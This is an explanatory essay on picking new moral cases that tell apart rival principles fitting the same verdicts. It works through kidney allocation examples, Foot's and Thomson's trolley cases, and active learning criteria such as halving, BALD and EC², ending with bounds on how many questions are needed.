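# Choosing new moral cases to tell apart rival principles that fit the same verdicts

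## When do rival moral principles fit the same verdicts, and how can a new case separate them?

A moral principle is a general rule about what is right, for instance that a scarce organ should go to the patient who has waited longest. Philosophers test such rules against judgements about particular situations. Computer scientists do something similar because they want decision tools, for organ allocation or driverless cars, that reflect the moral judgements of the people affected. They ask people about many situations and fit a rule to the answers. In both fields, several rules usually agree with the same handful of judgements but may disagree about the next situation. One remedy is to choose a new situation about which the rules disagree.

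### Two patients and one kidney

Suppose two patients, A and B, need a kidney and only one is available. A *case* is a described situation like this, with two or more options, and a person's answer about what is right in it is a *verdict*. A *principle* gives a verdict, or a probability of each verdict, for every case in its domain. The *candidate set* is the set of principles considered at the start. Here there are four: give the kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life, to the one who has waited longest, to the youngest, or to the one with the most dependants. If the patients tie on the feature a principle uses, that principle gives each an even chance.

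| Case | Patient | Life-years gained | Years waited | Age | Dependants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 6 | 30 | 2 |
| 1 | B | 10 | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 20 | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 6 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 20 | 4 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 10 | 4 | 30 | 1 |

In case 1, all four principles pick A. If the person also picks A, that doesn't help us tell which principle, if any, explains the choice. This problem is called *underdetermination*, which means that two or more principles fit all the verdicts collected so far.

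Case 2 swaps the patients' waiting times and dependants and changes nothing else. Life-years and youth now favour A, while waiting time and dependants favour B. This makes it a *separating case*, one on which at least two of the remaining principles give different verdicts. If the person picks A, that rules out longest wait and most dependants. In Case 3, A is 50 and would gain 20 years, while B is 30 but would gain only 10, perhaps because of another illness. Life-years now favours A and youth favours B, so either answer leaves only one principle.

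Case 3 is worth asking only because of the answer to case 2. If the person had chosen B in case 2, the remaining principles would have been longest wait and most dependants. The two patients in case 3 tie on both, so the right follow-up would have been a pair in which one patient had waited longer and the other had more dependants. Choosing each new case based on the earlier answers is called *adaptive questioning*.

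The candidates still consistent with every verdict make up the *version space*. The term comes from machine learning, where Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a way of learning rules from examples by throwing out every rule that conflicts with a new one. (The program he had in mind, Meta-DENDRAL, learned rules about chemical spectra.) If H is the candidate set and the person has given verdicts y₁ to yₙ on cases x₁ to xₙ, then the version space is

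V = { h in H : h(x₁) = y₁, …, h(xₙ) = yₙ }.

Each verdict either shrinks V or leaves it unchanged, and the order of the verdicts does not affect which principles remain. If the person follows one of the listed principles and never answers by mistake, that principle stays in V. A single mistaken answer can remove it permanently, so people who make mistakes have to answer more questions than this example suggests.

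The last remaining principle may still not be the one a person follows. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general setup, in which each patient is a list of features, a person's preferences are a function that turns the list into a score, and the patient with the higher score gets the kidney. Each of the four principles is a function of one feature, but a function can also combine features, for example by adding years of life gained to years waited. This sum gives A and B scores of 26 and 12 in case 1, 22 and 16 in case 2, and 24 and 14 in case 3. Someone who follows it will choose A all three times, as will someone who considers only life-years gained. The questions didn't rule out the sum because it wasn't among the principles being compared.

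### Why ordinary cases seldom help

Separating cases would be common if each of the four features were equally likely to favour A or B, independently of the others. Ignoring ties, there are sixteen possible patterns. In two of them, all the features favour the same patient, so the principles agree. In eight, one principle disagrees with the other three, and in six the principles split evenly. Seven in eight cases would therefore separate at least some of the principles.

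A younger recipient generally has more years left to gain, so "most life-years" and "youngest first" tend to pick the same patient. Suppose they agree in nine out of ten ordinary pairs of patients. Someone who decides twenty such pairs will meet, on average, two that tell the principles apart, and has about a one in eight chance of meeting none. A long record of decisions can therefore contain very little evidence about which of the two principles fits better.

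Questionnaires can have the same problem. Keswani and colleagues reproduce a comparison from a kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which participants chose between two patients. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependants and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no dependants and has waited one year. Both would gain 25 years of life. Choosing A counts against the principle of favouring whoever works more, but it doesn't show whether a participant favours the patient who has waited longer or the one with more dependants, because A is both.

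Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, examined the doctrine that one may sometimes bring about, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that one may not aim at. She pointed out that in real life, the harm people aim at is also the more certain one. A man on the track might find a foothold and survive the tram, and the driver would not then get down and kill him, whereas someone who needs the man dead will make sure he dies. So an everyday verdict against aiming at a death might really be a verdict against making a death certain. To separate the two, Foot stipulated that the death is certain either way and then looked at the verdicts again.

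The drawback is that, to separate features that normally go together, the questioner has to describe an unusual situation, like that of the 30-year-old in case 3 who stands to gain so little. Whether verdicts on such cases deserve any authority is a separate dispute.

### Cases built by hand

Foot's essay is an early and very clear example of the whole procedure, without any formal apparatus. She began with pairs of cases. The driver of a runaway tram may steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one, but a judge may not frame and execute an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages. Doctors may divide a scarce drug among five patients instead of giving it all to one who needs the full dose, but they may not kill a man to make a serum from his body.

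Double effect explains both contrasts, since only the judge and the serum-makers aim at a death. Foot's rival explanation, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to aid them, gives the same verdicts in these four cases. The driver must injure someone whatever he does, and the doctors with the drug are only choosing whom to aid, while the judge and the serum-makers would injure one person to aid five.

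Foot then built a case on which the two principles give different verdicts. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect and of no use to anyone, so under double effect the case belongs with the scarce drug. Under Foot's principle it belongs with the serum, because the hospital would be injuring one person to aid others. Foot thought the hospital plainly could not treat this like the drug case, and she concluded that the distinction between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it plays only a subsidiary role in such verdicts.

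Elizabeth Anscombe did not share all of Foot's starting verdicts. In a reply to Foot's essay, she saw nothing wrong with giving the whole dose to the single patient. A version space depends on whose verdicts it must fit, so Anscombe's would have differed from Foot's.

Judith Jarvis Thomson later used the technique to test Foot's own principle, which she stated in *The Trolley Problem* (1985) as the claim that killing one is worse than letting five die. This explains why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor and transplant his organs into five dying patients. It also permits the driver to turn, because a driver who does nothing will have killed five, not merely let them die. Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander next to a switch, who kills nobody by doing nothing. The principle forbids the bystander from throwing the switch, but Thomson judged that the bystander may throw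 it.

Thomson next considered whether the cases differ because the surgeon uses his victim and the bystander does not. On her test, an agent uses a person only if the agent could not have saved the five had that person vanished just beforehand. The surgeon needs the young man, but the bystander does not need the lone workman. Thomson then changed the case so that the side track loops back to the main line and only the workman's heavy body can stop the trolley before it reaches the five, which means the bystander needs him too. She still thought it permissible to turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track could hardly make a major moral difference, but she reported that some people felt more uneasy about this case.

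What she put in its place has two parts. One may redirect onto one person a threat that is already heading for five, provided that the means do not themselves infringe that person's rights. The footbridge case shows why the proviso is there. Shoving a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path also makes the thing that threatens five threaten one instead, and everybody to whom Thomson had put the case called it wrong. Without the proviso her principle would have allowed it. (The footbridge was already nine years old by then: according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020), it comes from the 1976 paper in which she coined the phrase "trolley problem".)

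The wording of the question also matters. Thomson asked whether the agent *may* turn the trolley. Everyone she asked about the driver said yes, and some said that he *must*. A principle that always requires saving the greater number agrees with Thomson's that the bystander may turn the trolley, but the two differ over whether he may leave the switch alone. Asking only whether he may turn the trolley therefore can't separate them.

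These eliminations are only as reliable as the verdicts they depend on, and I don't expect everyone to agree about the loop case.

By 2008, in a paper that Kamm (2024) discusses at length, Thomson herself had come to think that the distinction between killing and letting die might resolve the trolley problem after all. Anyone who withdraws the verdict on the switch case has to reconsider the principle that the verdict had ruled out.

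### Principles that no case can separate

Some rival principles agree on every recorded case but disagree on cases that could be invented. Suppose a hospital's records list only patients whose expected gain in life-years falls steadily with age. Then "most life-years" and "youngest first" agree on every pair in the records, and a questioner has to invent a patient to tell them apart. Other principles agree on every case that anyone could invent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an example. One theory holds that an act is right because no alternative has a better outcome, measured in pleasure over pain. Another holds that an act is right because it accords with God's will, and adds that God wills people to maximise pleasure over pain. The two theories permit exactly the same acts but disagree about why those acts are right.

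One can construct such twins by including whatever a theory counts as relevant about an action among that action's consequences, a method that Baumann's chapter *Going Algorithmic* traces to the philosopher James Dreier. If a theory forbids breaking promises, its twin counts a broken promise as a bad consequence.

This first step does not quite succeed, because some cases still separate the original theory from its twin. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. According to the original theory, Abe should keep his promise, but according to the twin he should break it, because two broken promises are a worse consequence than one. Defenders of the recipe reply by ranking outcomes separately for each agent, so that an agent's own broken promise counts for more in that agent's ranking. The two theories then agree about Abe's case. Some philosophers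 claim that the recipe works for every plausible theory that does not already judge acts by their outcomes, but others dispute both this claim and the idea that goodness can be relative to each agent.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How It Matters*, called this general phenomenon the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content". A theory's deontic content is its verdicts about what one ought to do. Baumann, in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, compares this underdetermination to rival scientific theories that fit all the evidence, and stresses that it does not come from vague or conflicting judgements. Some versions of the thesis concern all possible moral judgements. For choosing cases, principles that give the same verdict in every case count as a single candidate, and any choice between them has to rest on something other than verdicts, such as which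 gives the better explanation.

### What active learning adds

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner picks which examples to have labelled so that it needs as few labels as possible. Keswani and colleagues describe a loop for moral questions in which the learner chooses a comparison, records the person's response, finds the hypothesis that best fits all the responses so far, and repeats. Researchers compare this with a *random baseline*, the same loop with cases drawn at random, to judge whether choosing the cases was worth the effort.

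Unlike Foot and Thomson's approach, the procedure requires writing down the candidate principles in advance. It also scores every possible case, whereas Foot and Thomson relied on ingenuity to find a good one. In the kidney example, a crude score would count the principles on each side and favor an even split, so case 2, which divides them two against two, would beat any case that sets one principle against three, though more refined scores exist. The procedure stops when one principle is left, when the remaining principles agree on every available case, or when the agreed number of questions runs out.

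The philosophers also had an advantage over a program with a fixed list of principles. Each time a case defeated a principle, Thomson thought of a new one, which a program limited to the four kidney principles cannot do. Suppose the person who adds years gained to years waited has answered A three times, leaving life-years as the only principle that fits. In a fourth case, patient A would gain 12 years and has waited one, while patient B would gain 10 and has waited six, and the two are alike in age and dependants. The sums are 13 and 16, so the person says B. Life-years favours A, so the version space is now empty. Either one of the answers was a mistake or the right principle was never on the list, and the four verdicts alone are not enough to tell which.

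## How is the most informative case chosen?

A program needs a score to rank the available cases and choose the next one, and researchers have proposed several. These scores mostly produce similar rankings on simple problems, but the rankings differ when people make mistakes or when one principle has many slightly different versions.

The kidney example is enough to compare them. In case 1, all four principles pick patient A, a 4–0 split. Case 2 splits them 2–2. Swapping only the waiting times in case 1 gives a 3–1 split, because longest wait then picks B while the other three still pick A. We first assume that the four principles are equally likely and that the person never answers by mistake.

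### Halving the version space

The simplest score is the crude one from the previous section, which favours the most even split. Computer scientists call this rule generalized binary search. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, writes h(x) = +1 if hypothesis h gives one answer to question x and −1 if it gives the other, and picks the question

x* = the x that minimises | Σ h(x) |, summed over all h in V.

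If +1 stands for patient A, case 1 has a sum of 4, the 3–1 case has a sum of 2 and case 2 has a sum of 0, so case 2 comes first.

Counting the principles on each side makes sense only if they are equally likely. Otherwise the program adds up their probabilities, and the score is the expected share of probability that the answer will remove. If the principles that pick A have a total probability of p, this share is 2p(1 − p), which gives 0.5 for case 2, 0.375 for the 3–1 case and 0 for case 1. Now suppose earlier surveys suggest that 70% of people go by life-years and 10% by each of the other principles. Case 2 then splits the probability 80 to 20 and scores only 0.32. The 3–1 case, which sets life-years against the other three, splits it 70 to 30 and scores 0.42, so it is now the better one to ask.

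### Putting the surviving principles to a vote

Halving requires a list of principles, and many candidate sets are too large to list. If a principle adds up weighted features of the patients, every possible set of weights is a separate hypothesis. There are infinitely many, and working out how a given case divides them is usually impractical. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed drawing an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space and choosing a question that splits this committee evenly between two answers. A larger committee brings the method closer to exact halving.

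To rank cases that don't split the committee evenly, one can use *vote entropy*. For a committee of C members, of whom v(y) vote for verdict y, it is

VE(x) = − Σ (v(y)/C) · log₂(v(y)/C), summed over the verdicts y.

Entropy measures how hard something is to predict. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Put all four kidney principles on the committee, and the results are:

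- **2–2 split:** −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit
- **3–1 split:** −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.811 bits
- **4–0 split:** 0 bits

(Seung and colleagues derived the same expression with volumes of the version space in place of votes.)

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a version with two committee members. Their program draws a case at random, draws two hypotheses from the version space, and puts the case to the person only if the two disagree. Two independent draws disagree half the time in a 2–2 case, three times in eight in a 3–1 case, and never in a 4–0 case. These probabilities equal the halving scores because the chance that two draws differ is also 2p(1 − p). Once drawn, a good case is therefore more likely to be put to the person than a poor one, although the program doesn't search for the best case.

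Drawing cases at random can help avoid meaningless ones. Freund and colleagues describe how Baum and Lang tried to train a network on handwriting using images that the program had made up. Many of the images contained no recognisable character, so nobody could label them. A program that assembles patients feature by feature could likewise produce a 90-year-old who stands to gain 60 years of life.

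Random draws also protect against a narrower failure. Suppose a person trades life-years against waiting time at one unknown rate for adults and another for children. A well-chosen question about adults always halves the version space, so the program could ask about adults forever, gain a full bit each time, and learn nothing about the rate for children. Freund and colleagues use a simpler version of this problem, with two unknown thresholds, to show that gaining information quickly does not guarantee good predictions. If the cases arrive at random, some will concern children, and the committee will keep disagreeing about those until the program asks about them.

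### Expected information gain

In 1956 the statistician Lindley used Shannon's theory of information to measure how much an experiment can teach someone who already holds some view of the matter. He meant it for experiments that aim at knowledge and not at an immediate decision. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, describe his measure as widely used for choosing designs. Applied to principles, it is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

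EIG(x) = H(h) − Σ p(y | x) · H(h | x, y), summed over the verdicts y, where H(h) = − Σ p(h) · log₂ p(h).

Four equally likely principles have an entropy of 2 bits. Either answer to case 2 leaves two principles, or 1 bit, so the expected gain is 1 bit. The 3–1 case has a three in four chance of leaving three principles, or 1.585 bits, and a one in four chance of leaving one principle, or 0 bits. The average remaining entropy is 1.189 bits, so the expected gain is 0.811 bits.

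These figures match the vote entropies. They always do when the committee contains every surviving principle, all the principles are equally likely, and people make no mistakes. The questioner is then uncertain about the verdict only because they don't know the principle.

Statisticians also developed designs for telling rival models apart. Box and Hill (1967), working with models of chemical reaction mechanisms, chose the next experiment by how much they expected it to change the models' probabilities, using entropy to measure the change. Atkinson and Fedorov (1975) assumed that one of two models was true and looked for the experiment that the other would fit worst, even with its parameters refitted as well as possible. Refitting matters for moral principles too, because a principle with adjustable weights can imitate a simpler rival on many cases.

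People do make mistakes, and the formula can allow for them. With an error rate of 10%, a principle that favours A predicts the verdict A with probability 0.9 instead of 1. The calculation is easiest in a form that Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) gave in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ p(h) · H(y | x, h), summed over the principles h.

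Here H(y | x) is the overall uncertainty about the verdict, and the sum is the average uncertainty that would remain if the questioner knew which principle the person follows. Subtracting the sum from H(y | x) leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the principle. This difference equals Lindley's quantity because learning the verdict reduces uncertainty about the principle by the same amount, on average, as learning the principle reduces uncertainty about the verdict.

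In case 2 the overall uncertainty is 1 bit. Under any single principle it is 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 split, so the gain is 0.531 bits. In the 3–1 case the probability of verdict A is ¾ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.7, so the overall uncertainty is 0.881 bits and the gain is 0.412 bits. In case 1 every principle gives A a probability of 0.9, so both uncertainties are 0.469 bits and the gain is 0.

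The rearranged version also takes much less computation, because it needs only the current probabilities. Lindley's version requires updated probabilities for every possible answer to every possible case. With 1,000 cases and two answers each, that means 2,000 updates before each question. Houlsby and colleagues named the rearranged method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

### Disagreement is different from a near-tie

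Uncertainty sampling is a shortcut that selects the question with the least predictable answer. It uses H(y | x) but omits the term that should be subtracted from it.

Case 3 shows the problem if the person chose B in case 2. The two remaining principles, longest wait and most dependants, each give A a probability of 50%. The verdict is as unpredictable as possible, but knowing the person's principle would not make it any more predictable, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

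In another case, one principle predicts A with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%. The overall chance of A is again 50%, so uncertainty sampling rates the two cases equally. But under either principle, the uncertainty about the answer is only 0.469 bits, so the answer provides 0.531 bits of information about which principle is right.

*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011) makes the same point with a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A program that has learned this will always predict heads and be wrong 45% of the time, and seeing more tosses won't make its predictions more accurate.

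A choice between two identical patients is an exact tie, but it is also the least useful kind of case. The information formula in Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, gives such comparisons the lowest possible score.

Near-ties can be informative, however, when only one quantity is unknown. The Stanford slides start with a model of this kind, in which the unknown might be a student's ability. The information in a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so the best exam question is one that the student has an even chance of getting right. Similarly, if the only thing unknown about a person is how many years of waiting they would trade for a year of life, the questioner should ask about two patients who nearly tie at the current best guess. This near-tie is informative because a slightly higher rate favours one patient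 and a slightly lower rate favours the other.

When several weights are unknown, it also matters which features differ between the two patients, so closeness to a tie is no longer enough to identify the best case. In their simulations, Keswani and colleagues compared a method based on closeness to a tie, which fits a boundary between the two answers and picks the comparison nearest to it, with one that uses BALD.

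Vote counting has a related flaw. Suppose one principle predicts A with probability 51% and another predicts it with probability 49%. If each principle counts as one vote for its likelier verdict, the vote is tied and the vote entropy is one bit, but the information gain is only about 0.0003 bits.

Houlsby and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing BALD with eight other methods on three artificial data sets and eleven adapted from standard collections. Vote counting and uncertainty sampling both did badly on an artificial set that had a block of noisy examples at the boundary between the two answers. On most of the real data, vote counting needed only slightly more examples than BALD, apparently because those data contained little noise. None of the data were moral verdicts. With moral verdicts, the harm from noise would depend on how often people are close to undecided. Houlsby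 and colleagues also found that BALD sometimes did poorly on the first few examples, and they suggest choosing those at random.

### When only the principle matters

So far, each principle has had one version. But someone who cares about both life-years and waiting time must trade them off at some rate, and a questioner may need to know only whether the person combines the two, not the exact rate.

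This example compares two cases under five hypotheses. The first hypothesis counts only life-years gained. The other four also add w life-years for each year waited, with w equal to 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each hypothesis has a probability of one in five, and the person is assumed to make no mistakes. The two cases are case 2 and the last case of the previous section, here called case 4, in which A gains 12 life-years and has waited one year, while B gains 10 and has waited six.

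| Hypothesis | Case 2 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years alone | A | A |
| Combined, w = 1 | A | B |
| Combined, w = 2 | A | B |
| Combined, w = 3 | B | B |
| Combined, w = 4 | B | B |

Case 2 splits the hypotheses 3–2 and case 4 splits them 1–4, so the halving rule selects case 2, which helps determine the rate. This is the wrong choice because either answer to case 4 would show which principle the person follows, while case 2 has a 60% chance of leaving both principles possible.

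*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives an example in which the halving rule does badly. All but one of n equally likely hypotheses belong to the same class, and each question tests whether one particular hypothesis is true. Asking about the exception identifies the class with one question. But the halving rule rates all the questions equally, so it may need n/2 of them on average, or 50 if there are 100 hypotheses.

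Giving each principle the same total probability, however many versions it has, would fix the problem in the example above, but not in general. In the example, life-years alone would get one half and each combined version one eighth. Case 4 would then split the probability evenly, so the halving rule would select it. But if both principles had several versions, a case that divided each principle's versions in half would also split the probability evenly, and the answer would not favour either principle.

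A better remedy is to measure only information about the principle. Houlsby and colleagues give a formula that averages each principle's predictions over its versions, then computes how uncertain the verdict remains under that principle. In case 2, the overall chance of A is 60%, so the entropy of the verdict is 0.971 bits. Life-years alone leaves no uncertainty about the verdict, while the combined principle leaves 1 bit because its versions divide evenly. Weighted by the principles' probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the remaining uncertainty averages 0.8 bits, so the gain is 0.971 − 0.8 = 0.171 bits. Case 4 gains 0.722 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the principle.

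Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, had the same problem with models of how people judge the dissimilarity of faces. They were comparing six neural networks, and any of a network's layers might be the one that matched human judgement. Choosing faces to separate layers would have helped little in finding the best network, so the researchers treated the layer as an unknown they did not need to identify and generated faces that would separate whole networks. They showed these faces to 30 people, randomly generated faces to another 30, and faces spaced evenly from similar to dissimilar to 30 more. One network predicted people's judgements significantly better than all the others only when the faces were designed to separate the networks.

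### Cutting edges

Golovin and colleagues' own solution is an algorithm called equivalence class edge cutting, or EC². Imagine every hypothesis as a point on a sheet of paper. Draw a line, or edge, between any two points that belong to *different* principles, and none between versions of the same principle. The edge between h and h′ has the weight

w(h, h′) = p(h) · p(h′).

An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses the edge joins. EC² chooses the question whose answer is expected to cut the most edge weight, and it stops when no edges are left, because all the remaining hypotheses then belong to one principle.

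The five hypotheses above give four edges, one from life-years alone to each combined version, and each edge weighs 1/25. Either answer to case 4 cuts all four edges, for a score of 0.16. In case 2, answer B (probability 0.4) also cuts all four, but answer A (probability 0.6) cuts only two. Case 2's expected score is therefore 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.112, so EC² chooses case 4.

When every principle has a single version, EC² behaves much like halving. The four original kidney principles have six edges between them, each weighing 1/16. Either answer to case 2 leaves two principles and one edge, so it cuts a weight of 5/16, or 0.3125. In the 3–1 case, the likelier answer rules out one principle and cuts three edges, while the other answer cuts all six. The average weight cut is ¾ × 3/16 + ¼ × 6/16, or about 0.234, so case 2 is again the better choice.

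Grouping can also handle wrong answers. Suppose a person will answer exactly one of N questions wrongly, and nobody knows which. Golovin and colleagues replace each principle with N copies, one for each answer that might be wrong, and put the copies in the same class. If every two principles differ on at least three cases, the answers to all N questions will still identify the right principle.

Real mistakes are less orderly. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that with noisy answers, some edges may remain even after the person has answered every question. Golovin and colleagues therefore aim only to find the hypothesis that would be most probable given answers to all the questions. They treat each complete set of answers as a point and group the sets that favour the same hypothesis into a class. But N two-option questions have 2ᴺ possible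 sets of answers, which is far too many to handle.

In practice, researchers use an approximation that needs only the current probabilities of the principles. This is the version that Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) used in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, an experiment on which definition of fairness people follow. The score is the expected sum of the squared probabilities after the answer, minus the present sum:

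Δ(x) = Σ p(y | x) · Σ p(h | x, y)² − Σ p(h)².

The outer sum runs over the verdicts y and the inner sums run over the principles h. The sum of squares is 1 when one principle is certain and smallest when all are equally likely, so a large increase means that the probability has become more concentrated.

With n equally likely principles and no mistakes, the approximation gives every separating case a score of exactly 1/n, however lopsided the split. For four such principles, the present sum is 4 × 1/16 = 0.25. Either answer to case 2 leaves two principles at one half each, which makes the new sum 0.5 and the score 0.25. In the 3–1 case, the likelier answer leaves three principles at one third each, with a sum of ⅓, and the other answer leaves one, with a sum of 1. The average new sum is ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = 0.5, so the score is again 0.25. The exact method keeps the original weights of the edges,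 whereas the approximation rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 after each answer, which removes the advantage of an even split.

Allowing for mistakes breaks the tie: at an error rate of 10%, the 2–2 split scores 0.160 and the 3–1 split scores 0.143. The table gives all the scores for the four kidney principles. Its rows use different units, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Score | 2–2 split | 3–1 split | 4–0 split |
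|---|---|---|---|
| Halving: expected share removed | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Vote entropy (bits) | 1.000 | 0.811 | 0 |
| Expected information gain, no errors (bits) | 1.000 | 0.811 | 0 |
| Expected information gain, 10% errors (bits) | 0.531 | 0.412 | 0 |
| EC², exact, no errors | 0.313 | 0.234 | 0 |
| EC², approximate, no errors | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| EC², approximate, 10% errors | 0.160 | 0.143 | 0 |

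Golovin and colleagues tested the approximation on four theories of how people choose between lotteries. They simulated people who followed one of the theories but made more mistakes when the two lotteries were close in value. The approximation identified the right theory more often than information gain, which did better than random questions. Halving and uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than random questions. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the approximation, and both still beat random questions. I therefore don't think the choice between the approximation and information gain matters much.

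### The cost of looking one question ahead

All these rules are greedy, meaning they choose the next question as if it were the last. An ideal questioner would plan the whole tree of questions and follow-ups in advance. Nowak notes that finding the best such tree is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for large problems. Even looking two questions ahead takes a lot of computation. For each of the 9,262 possible questions in the fairness experiment, a program would have to score every possible follow-up under each of two answers, which requires about 170 million evaluations to choose one question.

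Choosing each case without planning ahead often adds few questions. If each principle has one version and people make no mistakes, Golovin and colleagues report that the halving rule needs, on average, at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where p is the prior probability of the least likely principle. For four equally likely principles, that factor is about 2.4. This is a worst-case limit, and in the kidney example the halving rule needs two questions, the fewest possible.

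Greedy rules work poorly when two questions are useful only in combination. Suppose there is an even chance that the person has misread the instructions and is clicking on the patient who should *not* get the kidney. Case 1 would reveal this, since all four principles pick A, but not which principle the person follows. Case 2 alone doesn't reveal the principle either, because the answer A could come from someone who follows life-years or youth and read the instructions correctly, or from someone who follows waiting time or dependants and misread them. Together the two cases provide 1 bit of information about the principle, although each provides 0 bits alone.

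Suppose there are also blunt questions, such as "Is waiting time the only thing that matters?", that people answer correctly even if they have misread the other instructions. A blunt question gives 0.811 bits of information about the principle, so a greedy rule that measures only this information will keep choosing blunt questions. With four principles this does no harm. With 1,024 principles, it takes about 512 questions on average, whereas checking for the misreading first and then halving the remaining principles with each question takes 11. The example follows a construction by Golovin and colleagues, who prove that the same thing can happen with any greedy rule that uses only the probabilities of the classes.

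Exact EC² avoids this problem. It treats "life-years, read correctly" and "life-years, misread" as two versions of one principle, so the four principles become eight hypotheses. Case 1 and case 2 each cut a weight of 18/64, and a blunt question cuts 15/64 on average. Case 1 scores for ruling out half of the hypotheses, even though all four principles survive. Golovin and colleagues prove that the average number of questions EC² needs is never more than 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best plan, where p is now the probability of the least likely version.

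That guarantee does not cover the approximation, which uses only the probabilities of the principles. It gives case 1 and case 2 a score of 0 and a blunt question 0.25, so it too selects the blunt questions. A questioner who suspects that some people will misread the instructions can avoid the problem by asking case 1 first, whatever its score.

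## How many answers are needed to tell the principles apart?

If people never answer by mistake, the number of questions needed depends on how evenly the available cases split the candidate principles. Mistakes increase that number by an amount that depends on the error rate and on how sure the questioner wants to be.

### Answers without mistakes

If each question has two possible answers, n questions have 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers. Telling N principles apart therefore takes at least log₂ N questions, and Nowak judges his method against this minimum. Two questions can be enough for four principles, ten for 1,024 and twenty for a million, but only if some case splits the remaining principles evenly at every step.

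At the other extreme, each case tests a single principle. Suppose twenty candidate principles all give the kidney to whoever has waited longest, except that each lets a different profession, such as nurses or firefighters, jump the queue. If a nurse has waited less than a teacher, only the nurse principle picks the nurse. Finding the right principle may take nineteen questions, and takes about ten and a half on average. The answers so far give no hint about which profession to try next, so a random order works as well as any other.

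Random questions also do well in the much easier situation where the principles' verdicts are as unrelated as coin tosses, because almost any case then splits the remaining principles roughly in half. With 1,024 such principles, random cases would single out one after 11.3 questions on average, compared with a minimum of ten. Choosing cases saves the most questions when cases that split the principles evenly exist but are rare.

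### Finding a rate of exchange

Suppose a person cares about both life-years and waiting time, and the questioner wants to know how many life-years outweigh one extra year of waiting. Call this number w, and assume it lies between 0 and 16. In each case, B has waited one year longer than A, but A would gain more life-years. The person picks A if the extra life-years exceed w. Bisection means always setting the extra life-years at the middle of the remaining range. For someone whose w is 5.5, it goes like this:

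| Question | A's extra life-years | Verdict | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | A | 0 to 8 |
| 2 | 4 | B | 4 to 8 |
| 3 | 6 | A | 4 to 6 |
| 4 | 5 | B | 5 to 6 |

If each answer halves the remaining range, four answers narrow it from 16 life-years to 1, and two more narrow it to a quarter of a life-year. If the questioner instead picked A's extra life-years at random between 0 and 16, the average remaining range after n questions would be 32/(n + 2) life-years. Reducing that average to 1 would take 30 questions, and reducing it to a quarter would take 126.

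Stanford's slides use the same search to find how someone weighs two kinds of error in a classifier, such as missed diseases and false alarms. The number of questions grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the precision required. This is slower growth than the 1/ε² of a general method for estimating two weights. For a classifier with K classes, the search takes on the order of K² log(1/ε) questions.

### Where choosing helps and where it doesn't

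A questioner may be satisfied with a principle that predicts 99% of a person's verdicts in ordinary cases, leaving an error rate, ε, of 1%. According to Dasgupta (2005), *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, finding a single threshold like w to within ε takes about 1/ε answers if the questions are random and about log(1/ε) if they are chosen. Ignoring constants, that is 100 answers or 7.

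Dasgupta also showed that this advantage is easily lost. Suppose a person goes by waiting time, except that patients in one age band get priority. The band could be anywhere and affects only 1% of cases. There are then a hundred places to look, and each verdict that follows waiting time rules out only one. The questioner must try about fifty to have an even chance of finding the band, however they choose the cases. If the band affected 20% of cases, random questions would hit it after five attempts on average, and bisection could then find its two edges.

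Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measure this difficulty with the star number. It is the largest number of cases that can be collected around one principle so that, for each case, some rival disagrees with the principle about that case and no other in the collection. The star number is 2 for a single threshold, between 20 and 22 for bands that cover at least a tenth of the range, and infinite for bands of any width. When the answers contain no mistakes, the number needed in the worst case is at least on the order of the star number or 1/ε, whichever is smaller.

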